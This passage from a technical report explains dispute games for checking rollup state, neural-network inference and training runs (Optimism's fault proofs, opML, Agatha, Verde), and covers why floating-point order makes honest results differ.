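After move 3, the players agree on block 102 and disagree on block 103. The challenger now runs the program from block 102 to recompute block 103 and test the disputed root. In move 4, the challenger commits to the program's final state, which records that the root is invalid. The proposer needs a trace that ends with the opposite result, so it must get at least one instruction wrong, in this example instruction 5.

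Move 7 is at the bottom of the tree, where the only reply is to have the contract execute an instruction. The challenger gives the contract the state after instruction 4, along with proofs for any memory that instruction 5 uses. The contract checks that this state matches the proposer's hash from move 5. It then executes instruction 5 and gets a result that does not match move 7, which refutes move 7.

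Once the clocks run out, the contract works back up the tree. A claim falls if at least one reply to it stands. Since move 7 has fallen, move 6 stands and defeats move 5. Move 4 therefore stands and defeats move 3, so move 2 stands and defeats the opening claim.

This rule also protects against the saboteur that Nehab and Teixeira described, who joins the honest side and loses on purpose. In Optimism's game, an honest player can post a correct reply next to the saboteur's bad one, and one correct reply is enough.

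Honest players collect the bonds of the false claims they defeat, but they can lose this money to "freeloaders". If several replies to a false claim go unrefuted, the one for the earliest point in the trace gets the bond. A cheat can therefore get its bond back by attacking its own false claim at too early a point, if nobody refutes that attack. The game still reaches the correct result, but honest players have to refute the freeloader's reply to be paid.

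The contract that executes the last instruction simulates a fairly simple processor, MIPS, in a virtual machine called Cannon. Some instructions need outside data, such as an Ethereum block. A player loads this data beforehand into a separate contract, which checks it against its hash. If the data is too large to hash in one transaction, the player uploads it in 136-byte pieces, along with the hash function's internal state after each piece. Anyone can challenge one of these states, and the contract then recomputes only the step that produced it.

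The players' main expense is their bonds. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, a post on Optimism's governance forum, says an attacker would need about 300 ETH in bonds to play down to the last step, and would forfeit them if it lost. That was worth roughly $430,000 in early December 2026.

### Faults and fallbacks since 2024

Optimism opened disputes on OP Mainnet to everyone on 10 June 2024, as its *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced. By 17 August, the Optimism Foundation had gone back to accepting output roots only from a trusted proposer, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024).

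The reason was a series of outside audits. In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, listed twelve faults to fix: two of high severity, three medium and seven low. One high-severity fault let an attacker defeat a correct claim about block 13 with a trace that ran on to block 14. The other was a missing memory check in the virtual machine, which could have let an attacker run arbitrary code there, although OP Labs thought this infeasible in practice. A medium fault let an attacker skip the challenge period for large uploads and insert false data. The virtual machine also handled one MIPS shift instruction incorrectly. The proof that an honest party cannot lose assumes that the referee executes the last step correctly, and these faults put that assumption in doubt.

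Nobody had exploited any of the faults, and Mofi said that users' assets were never at risk. The Foundation could block individual games, switch to the trusted proposer, or pause withdrawals. But the switch invalidated pending withdrawals, so users had to prove them again and wait longer. The upgrade that would reopen the system was due on 11 September. One commenter on the forum objected that if such fallbacks were frequent, users would mostly be relying on the honesty of the council that oversees the system. This seems only partly right, because an honest challenger still matters whenever the game is open.

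Other rollups followed. Base, the rollup of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses Optimism's software and activated the dispute game in October 2024, according to The Defiant. Arbitrum opened its disputes to everyone when it adopted the BoLD protocol in early 2025, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026).

The forum post on the two later vulnerabilities describes steps that had become too large for the referee. Optimism's game leaves certain expensive functions, such as signature checks, to Ethereum. In the first fault, an attacker could give the signature function an enormous input, most of which it would ignore. If the input did not fit into an Ethereum transaction, nobody could load the result, and the game could end with the wrong winner. The second fault, which affected only test networks, arose because an Ethereum upgrade limited the gas one transaction could use. Optimism's developers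 fixed both faults before anyone exploited them.

These disclosures do not include the number of disputes players have started or any example of a dispute that stopped a real theft. The absence of known exploits is some evidence that the bonds and safeguards deter attackers. It is weaker evidence that the game would withstand a well-funded attack, because the developers assume that it still contains bugs and rely on monitoring and the power to block games.

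### The move towards validity proofs

Base replaced the interactive game on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). Base says it did so because withdrawals took at least seven days and because a false root could become final if challengers could not afford to dispute every bad proposal. A proposer now normally attaches a signature from a secure hardware enclave that has rerun the blocks. Anyone who finds an error can refute the root with a validity proof and claim the bond. Someone still has to notice the error, but the parties no longer search for it move by move.

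OP Mainnet has been slower to change. The monitoring site L2BEAT still classified it as an optimistic rollup in July 2026. On 3 December, Optimism released software that lets proposers defend a challenged root with a validity proof. However, Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) found no sign that OP Mainnet's withdrawals had switched to this method.

On 20 January 2026, Phala, a smaller rollup, replaced its validity proofs with a version of Optimism's dispute game in which only approved parties could take part. L2BEAT found that the game did not work because its central program did not recognize Phala's chain and crashed when it ran. Phala returned to validity proofs on 2 February.

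## Disputes about neural network inference

A neural network can run on the same kind of virtual machine as any other program, and a contract can then settle a dispute about its output by executing one instruction. Conway and colleagues first built opML this way and tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Conway and Yao report in *opML is All You Need* that the network ran in the virtual machine within one second on a PC, and that a full dispute on a local test version of Ethereum took less than a minute.

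Large models need too much memory and run too slowly for this approach. opML's virtual machine simulates a 32-bit MIPS processor, which can address only 4 GB of memory. The 7-billion-weight version of the language model LLaMA takes up about 26 GB. The machine also executes one instruction at a time and cannot use a GPU, which performs thousands of multiplications at once. In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated that three image classifiers would run about 620 times slower on a restricted virtual machine like Arbitrum's than in ordinary software. Conway and Yao needed two minutes to generate a paragraph with Llama 2 on an ordinary processor. With the same slowdown, generating that paragraph would take about 20 hours, and each party to a dispute would have to wait that long for its own trace.

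### The two games in opML

Conway and colleagues therefore use the virtual machine only in the last part of a dispute. They describe compiling the same source code twice, once for speed on ordinary processors and GPUs and once for the virtual machine. In their matrix multiplication example, though, the two versions are separate pieces of code. One computes many entries of the product in parallel on a GPU, while the other computes them with three nested loops. The versions must give identical results, and opML ensures this by using fixed-point arithmetic and software floating point.

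If nobody objects to a result, only the fast version runs. If someone objects, the parties first play a game over the computational graph, whose operators opML calls nodes. The nodes have a fixed order, and the state after k nodes is the graph with the first k results filled in. The parties bisect over these states, which they can compute on their GPUs, to find the disputed node.

The second game concerns this node alone:

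1. The parties start from an empty memory image of the virtual machine and load the program for the disputed node.
2. They write the Merkle root of the agreed state into the part of the memory reserved for input.
3. They run the program and bisect over its instructions, as in Optimism's game.

The virtual machine never has to hold the whole model. Its memory contains short keys that identify pieces of data, such as the root from step 2. When the program needs a piece, the machine uses the key to fetch it from outside and discards it after use. Conway and colleagues call this lazy loading. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes up 67 MB at four bytes per weight, so a single node usually fits into 4 GB.

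Both games have to be about the same computation. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could start the second game with different weights, execute every instruction correctly, and win. To prevent this, opML requires a validity proof that the starting memory image follows from the agreed state. The contract checks this proof because building the image itself would use too much gas. When the program ends, the node's result is in the memory reserved for output, and a Merkle membership proof shows whether it matches the result the party claimed in the first game. opML therefore still needs some of the cryptography it was meant to avoid, but only to set up one memory image rather than for the whole network.

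### How much two games save

Suppose the graph has n nodes and each takes m instructions on the virtual machine. A party that commits to its whole trace, instruction by instruction, needs a Merkle tree with mn leaves. With two games, it needs a tree with n leaves for the graph and, if a dispute gets that far, a tree with m leaves for one node. The total falls from O(mn) to O(m + n). For 1,000 nodes of 100 million instructions each and 32-byte hashes, the figures are:

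| | One game | Two games |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 100 billion | about 100 million |
| Size of the leaves | 3.2 terabytes | 3.2 gigabytes |
| Rounds of bisection | 37 | 10 + 27 |

The parties hash, store and compute less, but they need just as many rounds of messages because log2(mn) = log2(m) + log2(n).

Conway and colleagues put the gain in computing time at a factor of α, which is how many times faster a GPU runs a node than the virtual machine does. They expect α to be in the tens or hundreds. The actual gain is somewhat smaller because the virtual machine still has to run the disputed node. If α is 100 in the example above, the GPU's share takes as long as a billion virtual-machine instructions, and the disputed node adds another 100 million. The parties then finish about 91 times faster than with one game.

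This assumes that all nodes are the same size. In the image classifiers that Zheng and colleagues examined, some operators were several orders of magnitude larger than others. If one node accounted for a tenth of all the instructions, a dispute over that node would be only about nine times faster. Conway and colleagues suggest adding a third game when a node is still too large.

### Agatha's circuits

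Zheng and colleagues had already designed a two-level search over the computational graph in 2021 and derived the same reduction in size. VGG16, the largest classifier they tested, has 186 operators but about 30 billion basic arithmetic operations. Listing the arithmetic operations would take more than 600 GB.

Agatha has no virtual machine. In the second game, the parties break the disputed operator down into a circuit, a fixed list of basic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Eighteen kinds of operation cover every operator Agatha supports, and the contract can perform all eighteen. Ethereum has no floating-point arithmetic, so the contract emulates it with integers.

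The Agatha paper gives the example of multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6), which gives (17, 39). The circuit has six entries, each recording an operation and its inputs:

1. 1 × 5
2. 2 × 6
3. 3 × 5
4. 4 × 6
5. 5 + 12
6. 15 + 24

Suppose a dishonest provider takes 2 × 6 to be 13 and claims the result (18, 39). The provider's first four entries match the challenger's, but its fifth is 5 + 13. The challenger finds this entry by working down the provider's Merkle tree, at each level choosing the leftmost branch that differs from its own. The provider must then show where the 13 came from. The parties agreed beforehand on how the entries connect, so the provider has to point to entry 2. The contract multiplies 2 by 6, gets 12, and rules against the provider.

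This prior agreement also fixes the order of additions inside an operator, which the name "matrix multiplication" does not specify. It needs to be prepared only once per model. Hashing the circuits took about a minute for MobileNet, the smallest classifier, and 27 minutes for VGG16.

Zheng and colleagues found that the three classifiers ran 3% slower on average with Agatha than in the unmodified software. Posting an undisputed result used as much gas as three simple Ethereum payments, and the most expensive dispute used as much as 86 such payments. These tests used a simulated copy of Ethereum and models of at most 133 MB, so they give little indication of how Agatha would perform with a language model.

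opML added a general-purpose machine to this scheme. In a forum discussion of their first post on opML, Conway and colleagues argue that an application like LLaMA needs more than one pass through a fixed graph: it has to process its input, run the network many times and store intermediate results. A virtual machine can handle all of this, along with methods that are not neural networks, such as decision trees. Agatha has a simpler referee, which only has to do arithmetic. Nobody has compared their speeds directly, because Microsoft, where most of Agatha's designers worked, did not release its code.

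### Bisection over neurons

In an appendix to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that needs only one game, a search over individual neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is its activation. Two parties who disagree about a model's output start from a shared commitment to the correct weights and list all the model's neurons in a fixed order, inputs first.

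Bisecting over the activations alone would not work. Suppose a network has one input, 2, and three middle neurons that multiply it by 1, 2 and 3. An output neuron adds up the results:

| Position | Honest activation | Dishonest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 (output) | 12 | 15 |

Both parties have 4 at the midpoint, position 2, so the search would move to the second half and end at the output. There the honest party has 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 and the dishonest one has 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. Both sums are correct for their own inputs, so the referee cannot tell who is right. This problem does not arise with a virtual machine because its state includes the whole memory, whereas one activation is only a small part of the network's state.

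Anchuri and colleagues solve this by pairing each activation with a hash of all the activations before it. Each party commits to the full list of pairs in a Merkle tree. The pairs at position 2 now differ because their hashes cover position 1, so the search turns back and stops at position 1. In general, if the parties' pairs at some position match, so do all their earlier activations, unless someone has found a hash collision. When the search ends, the parties agree on every input to the disputed neuron. They reveal these inputs and the committed weights, and the referee recomputes the activation.

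A dispute over a network with n neurons takes about log2(n) rounds. Anchuri and colleagues recorded 192 arrays of 64 by 4,096 activations from Llama-2-7B, or about 50 million numbers, for a separate protocol that spot-checks random paths through the network. Bisecting a list that long would take 26 rounds. They give no timings for the refereed protocol, though they criticize the opML paper for its lack of experiments. Their figure of 5.8 milliseconds for committing to a trace comes from the spot-checking protocol, which hashes whole rows of activations rather than each neuron separately.

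The protocol would also need more rules for the referee before it could handle a language model. Its rule for the last step covers neurons that multiply activations by fixed weights, but a language model's attention layers also multiply activations by one another.

The last step is larger than in opML or Agatha. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the referee has to check 4,096 weights and 4,096 activations and do 4,096 multiplications. A client with a laptop could do this easily, but it would be expensive for a contract. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes an even coarser scheme, in which the parties bisect over the model's layers and then over the matrix multiplications within one layer, and a contract executes the disputed operation. For a large model this would be far too much work. Zheng and colleagues calculated that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 integer matrices would use over 3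 billion gas, 200 times the block limit at the time. The parties would need another game inside the multiplication, such as the one Truebit's designers proposed.

### Finding the disputed token

A language model generates text one token at a time. It runs the network on the text so far to score every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A wrong token becomes part of the input to every later run, so two answers that differ at one token often have little in common afterwards.

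Suppose an honest provider's answer begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and a dishonest one's begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The answers match up to the name of the city, so the dispute is about the run that produced the name. If both providers have published their full answers, the referee can find this point by reading them. If they have published only hashes, the providers can bisect over the tokens, which takes nine rounds for an answer of 500 tokens. The providers then search that run for the disputed operator.

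Models often pick tokens partly at random, so two honest providers could give different answers unless they use the same seed for their random number generators. The trace must also include the step that picks each token, because otherwise a dishonest provider could compute all the scores correctly and then choose the wrong token.

Caching can hide an error from the search. To save time, providers usually cache some results for earlier tokens and reuse them in each new run. A provider could corrupt its cache at token 10 without changing the output before token 40. If the search checked only the run for token 40, it might find that every operator had correctly processed the corrupted cache. The parties can guard against this by including the cache in the state they hash after each token, which would lead the search back to token 10. Alternatively, they can define the disputed run as one that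 recomputes everything from the text, without a cache.

Conway and colleagues outline a three-level game for training that narrows a dispute to one iteration, then one node, then one instruction. They do not describe a separate game over tokens, but text generation fits the same pattern, with tokens in place of iterations. For 500 tokens and the node sizes used earlier, the three levels would take 9, 10 and 27 rounds.

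A challenger can check an answer faster than the provider generated it, because the challenger already has the whole text and can run the neural network on all the tokens in parallel. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this method for inference on decentralized networks. VeriLLM normally accepts an answer if at least half of a group of verifiers agree, but the parallel check would work just as well for a lone challenger in a dispute game. However, the challenger must make sure its parallel run rounds numbers the same way as the provider's run.

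### What developers have deployed

ORA, the company that develops opML, announced in *OAO* that it had deployed the system on Ethereum with Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Blockworks' *ORA's on-chain AI oracle is now available on Ethereum mainnet* reported the launch and ORA's plans to add Optimism, Base, Polygon and Manta within weeks. The models run on a separate computer, which posts the result to a contract, although ORA describes them as running "directly on Ethereum". Anyone can challenge the result, and a successful challenge replaces it.

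This shows that contracts can request and receive answers from a model, but not that the dispute game works under attack, since the game runs only if somebody objects. ORA's announcement gives no figures for challengers or disputes. When a reader asked how long it takes to generate a fraud proof, nobody in the thread answered. In May 2025, an index of open-source software listed December 2024 as the date of the last change to the opML code.

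The best measurement for a language model comes from Conway and Yao's test of their own system. They ran a full dispute over the 7-billion-weight LLaMA in less than 20 minutes, using unoptimized code on a PC without a GPU. They used a local test version of Ethereum. On the real network, each message would also have to wait for a new block, which arrives about every twelve seconds, and an opponent could take much longer to reply.

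A reader of Conway and Yao's post pointed out that a dishonest provider could publish a false result and the Merkle root of the input, but keep the input secret. Nobody could then rerun the model, and the result would become final once the challenge window closed. Conway and Yao replied that opML assumes every challenger can get the input and the model. They suggested putting small inputs on Ethereum, and were interested in the reader's idea for a procedure to force a provider to publish missing data. They also acknowledged that giving challengers this access reduces privacy. A company with secret weights or a client with confidential prompts could not let strangers check answers this way.

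## Disputes about neural network training

A training run can have thousands of steps, so resolving a dispute about a trained model starts with finding the step that went wrong. Verde (Arun et al.) does this in two phases. The first phase compares hashes of saved training states, called checkpoints, to find the first step on which two providers differ. The second compares hashes of the operators within that step to find the first operator on which they differ. The referee then has to run at most one operator.

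The client specifies the network, its initial weights, the training data, and settings such as the optimizer and batch size. The referee can look up all of these but lacks the computing power to train the model. Verde also needs honest providers to get bitwise identical results, so Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library of operators that makes this possible, alongside it.

### Phase 1: finding the training step

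The simplest method would be for each provider to hash its state after every step and send the referee all the hashes. For large models this takes too long. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimizer state of three models on a computer with an Apple M3 chip, storing each number in four bytes (FP32). This took under a second for DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, about 2.5 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 15 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version. At that rate, hashing the largest model after each of 8,000 steps would take 33 hours.

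Providers therefore save and hash only N evenly spaced checkpoints during training. If their final hashes differ, each sends its N hashes, and the referee finds the first mismatch. Both providers rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving N new checkpoints that are closer together. They repeat this until the checkpoints are one step apart. Because N is small, Verde has providers send all the hashes in one message, which is quicker than a binary search.

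Suppose that N is 20 and a dishonest provider slips a poisoned document into step 5,230 of 8,000:

| Stage | Checkpoint every | Last match | First mismatch | Steps rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 400 steps | 5,200 | 5,600 | 0 |
| First rerun | 20 steps | 5,220 | 5,240 | 400 |
| Second rerun | 1 step | 5,229 | 5,230 | 20 |

The providers run step 5,230 once more for phase 2, bringing the total to 421 extra steps, or 5.3% of the original run. Each provider has hashed 60 checkpoints, which takes 15 minutes at the speed above. A binary search would have needed 13 rounds of messages instead of three. In each round, a provider's list of hashes must start and end with ones it has already sent, so the provider cannot switch to a different version of the run partway through.

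In general, the providers rerun a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the training, which adds up to 1/(N − 1). With N = 2 this is a whole extra run, as in ordinary bisection. A larger N makes disputes cheaper, but providers then have to store more checkpoints during every run, including the ones that nobody disputes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB in FP32:

| Checkpoints per level (N) | Training rerun in a dispute | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam's state |
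|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.32 TB | 0.96 TB |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.64 TB | 1.92 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues estimate that storage takes a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100, but they count only the weights. A provider also needs Adam's two running averages to resume training exactly, so the last column is more realistic.

These figures are calculated rather than measured. Arun and colleagues implemented the protocol in PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework, but their benchmarks measure the speed of RepOps, not the length of a dispute. Their GPUs also had too little memory to train all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP32.

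### Phase 2: finding the operator

The providers now agree on the state before one training step and disagree on the state after it. The referee could settle the dispute by running the step, but it would have to download a whole checkpoint and use more memory than the checkpoint takes up.

Phase 2 avoids this by dividing the step into operators. A network's usual computational graph covers only the forward pass. Verde extends it with nodes that load the data and the weights, nodes for the backward pass, and nodes for the optimizer update. Standard software can derive the backward pass automatically from the forward one. For the one-weight model from the start of this report, with w = 2, x = 3, a correct answer of 9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the extended graph could look like this:

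| Node | Part of the step | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loading | Load w from the checkpoint | 2 |
| 2 | Loading | Load the example from the dataset | 3 and 9 |
| 3 | Forward | Multiply w by x | 6 |
| 4 | Forward | Subtract the correct answer | −3 |
| 5 | Forward | Square the result to get the loss | 9 |
| 6 | Backward | Double the output of node 4 | −6 |
| 7 | Backward | Multiply by x to get the gradient | −18 |
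| 8 | Update | Subtract 0.01 times the gradient from w | 2.18 |

For each node, the provider draws up a record with the following contents:

- the nodes it receives data from and sends data to
- the operator and its settings
- a hash of each input tensor
- a hash of each output tensor

Each provider hashes its records and sends the hashes to the referee in the agreed order. For a graph of 10,000 nodes, each list is only 320 kilobytes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both providers for the full record of that node.

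### The referee's three cases

The two records must differ in at least one field, and the referee's next move depends on which.

**A wrong graph.** Suppose the dishonest provider raises the learning rate to 0.04 to make the model learn faster than the client wanted. Its record for node 8 has the wrong setting, and the new weight is 2.72. The referee compares both providers' records with the client's specification and rejects the one that doesn't match. It has to do this before checking the outputs, because 2.72 is the correct result of the altered operator. A provider that leaves out a node or connects two nodes wrongly loses in the same way.

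**A wrong input hash.** Suppose the dishonest provider changes the example's correct answer in the training data from 9 to 12. The two providers' records for node 2 then contain different hashes for the example. The referee has the dataset, so it can hash the real example and see which record matches. If the providers disagree about a weight or part of the optimizer state, the referee asks each for a Merkle proof that its value belongs to the starting checkpoint, and only the honest provider can supply one. An input can also come from an earlier node. If the dishonest provider feeds −60 into node 7, the referee opens the record of node 6, for which both providers sent the same hash. That record lists the hash of −6 as the output, so −60 is wrong.

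Suppose the provider gives a wrong output hash for node 7, claiming that the node outputs 18 instead of −18. The update would then lower the weight to 1.82 and make the model's prediction worse. In a real network, a provider could replace a gradient with any numbers this way. The records show the same operator and inputs, so the referee asks for the inputs, checks them against their hashes, and does the multiplication itself.

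The referee has to run an operator only in the third case. In the other two, it can find the right answer in the client's specification, the dataset, the agreed checkpoint or a record that both providers accept, all of which it can trust. None of these sources contains the output of the first operator on which the providers differ.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They say the largest operator in most language models is the multiplication of keys and queries in the attention layers, which the referee can split into pieces of a few dozen megabytes. The output layer of Llama-3.1-8B is a bigger problem because its weight matrix alone takes up about 2 GB in FP32, but the referee can split that multiplication too. If the referee is a smart contract, even the pieces may be too large. Arun and colleagues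 left a contract version for future work.

### Why the checkpoint hash has to cover the nodes

A dishonest provider could try to change its claim between the phases. Suppose the hashes in phase 1 covered only the weights and the optimizer state. The provider could claim in phase 1 that the new weight is 5, then send the hashes of the eight honest records in phase 2, which lead to 2.18. The two providers' lists would match, so the referee would have no disputed node to examine, even though the providers still disagreed about the result.

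Verde prevents this by defining the hash of a checkpoint as the Merkle root of all the node records from the step that produced it. The records of the update nodes contain hashes of the new weights, so the root still commits the provider to its training state. At the start of phase 2, the referee recomputes the root from each provider's list and compares it with the hash from phase 1. The root of the eight honest records doesn't match the one the dishonest provider sent earlier, so the switch fails.

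Checkpoints require more work than the 15-second figure suggests because, to build the tree, a provider must hash every tensor that enters or leaves a node during the checkpointed step, including activations and gradients. Arun and colleagues consider hashing time negligible compared with training, partly because a provider can do both at once. This is plausible for a provider that makes 60 checkpoints in a run of 8,000 steps, but less so for one that hashes every step.

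### What the client must fix beforehand

Two honest providers produce the same records only if the client's instructions leave nothing open. If the client forgot to specify the order of the data, the providers could load different examples at the very first step, and the referee would have no specification to tell it which of them was right. The instructions therefore have to cover at least:

- the initial weights and the graph, including the order of its nodes
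- the dataset, the order of the examples and the batch size
- the optimizer, its settings and the learning-rate schedule
- the random seeds, and the method of turning them into random numbers
- the number format and the version of the software

The method of generating random numbers matters because the same seed produces different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. For OPEN-1B, the auditable model described earlier, Donaghy and colleagues used a generator that computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. A single seed, 42, determined all the randomness in the run, including the order of the documents.

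A replay must also follow the original run's rules for exceptional cases. Donaghy and colleagues' training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient became too large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Without this rule, a replay would produce a different model, starting at the first skipped update.

Software updates can cause the same problem. Gensyn, the company where most of Verde's designers work, offers the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), a tool that gives identical results on different machines. According to Gensyn's *Welcome*, the introduction to its documentation, one update changed the last bits of a normalization operator's output. Some results from version 0.5.0 may therefore fail a check with version 0.8.0, even if everyone was honest.

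### Training across many GPUs

The 2025 version of Verde assumes that each provider trains on a single GPU. Developers of large models use many GPUs, and commonly give each one a different part of the batch. The GPUs add up their gradients before updating the weights. The result can depend on the number of GPUs, because standard software may distribute the data differently and because rounding makes the order of the additions matter.

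Donaghy and colleagues solved both problems for OPEN-1B, which they trained on 48 GPUs in six machines. They numbered the passages of training text from zero in a fixed order and assigned passage m to GPU m mod R, where R is the number of GPUs. Passage 90 would go to GPU 42 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 26 in a cluster of 32, but would be part of the same training step in both.

They also fixed the order of addition at three levels. Each GPU adds up the gradients from its own examples. The eight GPUs in a machine then add theirs in numerical order, and the six machines combine their totals in fixed pairs. A single device can later imitate all 48 GPUs by doing their work one after another and adding the gradients in the same order.

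In a test with six machines, the fixed order made the additions between machines about 3.5 times slower. Hashing the state after every step took another six seconds, or 21% of the running time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this delay by hashing on the GPUs themselves. Even without the hashing, training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software, mainly because of the reproducible operators.

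The method also had an unplanned test. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each time Donaghy and colleagues restarted it from an earlier checkpoint. They used the hashes from the first attempt to check that the repeated steps followed the same path.

At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of OPEN-1B and more than two years to replay the entire run. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. They don't narrow a disagreement down to one operator, so if an auditor reports a mismatch, someone else has to replay the step to see who is right. Replaying a step is manageable for a model as small as OPEN-1B. For a much larger one, a weak referee would need something like Verde's second phase, with a graph that covers the work of every GPU and the additions between them.

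### From Verde to Judge and Delphi

Gensyn first deployed Verde for inference, in an application called Judge that it added to its public test network on 27 August 2025. Judge uses an AI model to evaluate the answers of other models, and Verde is supposed to let anyone check that the evaluating model ran correctly. In the first demonstration, described in Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence came out step by step, and Judge then decided which answer was correct.

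Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes much the same two-phase search as the research paper, with an additional Merkle tree over all the training steps.

Compilers also posed a problem for Judge. Both providers must list the same nodes in phase 2, but compilers often split or merge operators to make a model run faster. Gensyn's compiler, for example, may turn one operator into a transposition, a multiplication and an addition. It labels all three with the number of the original node, so the parties can trace a disputed operation back to the client's graph. Neither of Gensyn's posts reports how many disputes, if any, Verde has had to settle in Judge.

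Gensyn has since turned to Delphi, a prediction market in which AI models decide the outcomes. Gensyn's *Overview* says that Delphi now runs with real money and that RL Swarm, the company's experiment in collaborative training, is on hold. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says that people who create a market can have an open model settle it inside REE. REE then issues a receipt with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and answer. Gensyn's *Receipts* says that checking whether a result is reproducible requires running the whole inference again. Rerunning it is simpler than a dispute game, but anyone checking an answer needs hardware that can run the model. REE supports models of up to 72 billion parameters and does not cover training.

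Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues (2026) continued research on Verde's approach in *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 and won the award for best poster.

### Rerunning only part of the training

Gensyn has proposed a method that takes less computation than running the whole job twice. One provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, and a second reruns one randomly chosen interval between two checkpoints. If they disagree about that interval, they can use the same dispute procedure as before. With 20 intervals, the second provider does only 5% of the work, but a provider that cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Gensyn therefore relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job.

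*SciCheck* (2026) uses a similar check for scientific experiments. A scientist divides a training run into segments and, after each pass through the data, publishes a Merkle root that commits to the segments from that pass. A random number generated after the root is published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments another scientist will rerun. The first scientist can delete the rest, which saves a lot of storage.

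If a run has 400 segments and the verifier checks 20, cheating that affects 40 segments has about an 88% chance of being caught, while cheating that affects one has a 5% chance. Spot checks are therefore good at catching providers who skip work throughout the run, but much worse at catching someone who tampers with a few steps to plant a backdoor. A backdoor planted so briefly might fade as training continues, however. *SciCheck* combines spot checks with statistical tests of the run.

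Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE, an auditing system for fine-tuning and inference, divides the work by layer as well as by step. For example, splitting 32 layers into groups of eight and 1,000 steps into groups of ten would give 400 blocks. The provider records only the values that pass between blocks. A verifier can then recompute one block without running the whole model, and check that its results match the recorded inputs of the next block.

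*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick tests of the model's behaviour during training. The paper tests this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs split across several GPUs, and reports little extra work for the provider. The method can also determine whether a particular piece of data was used in training.

Some of these methods don't require identical results. *SciCheck* measures how far the rerun's final weights are from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a limit derived from experiments. Verde requires identical results because it compares hashes.

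## Making honest machines agree to the last bit

The dispute games described so far compare hashes, so they work only if two honest parties running the same network get exactly the same numbers. On ordinary hardware they often don't. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations.

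A machine that keeps three significant digits can get different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, while the shorter FP16 keeps 11. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2:

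| Order of addition | Sum in FP32 | Rounded to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628…) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628… | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The FP32 sums differ by about two millionths. The first is just above the midpoint between two neighbouring FP16 numbers and the second is exactly on it, so they round in opposite directions and the difference grows about 8,000-fold.

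### Why the order changes

Each entry in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU divides this work among many small processors and combines their results. The number and size of these processors vary between GPU models, so software divides the sums differently on each. In some operations, many threads add to one shared total as they finish. Delays in fetching data from memory can change the order in which they finish, so even a single GPU can give different results on two runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese AI company's report on its language model, traces this problem mainly to the backward pass of training.

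In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab found that inference results vary because the load on the server varies. The forward pass of a language model usually has no such shared totals, but a provider processes many clients' requests together in a batch. Its software chooses a kernel, a GPU program for one operation, to suit the size of the batch.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers a, b, c and d. If the batch contains only this sum, the GPU splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four such sums, each processor computes whole sums in the order ((a + b) + c) + d. A client's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving language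 models, changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

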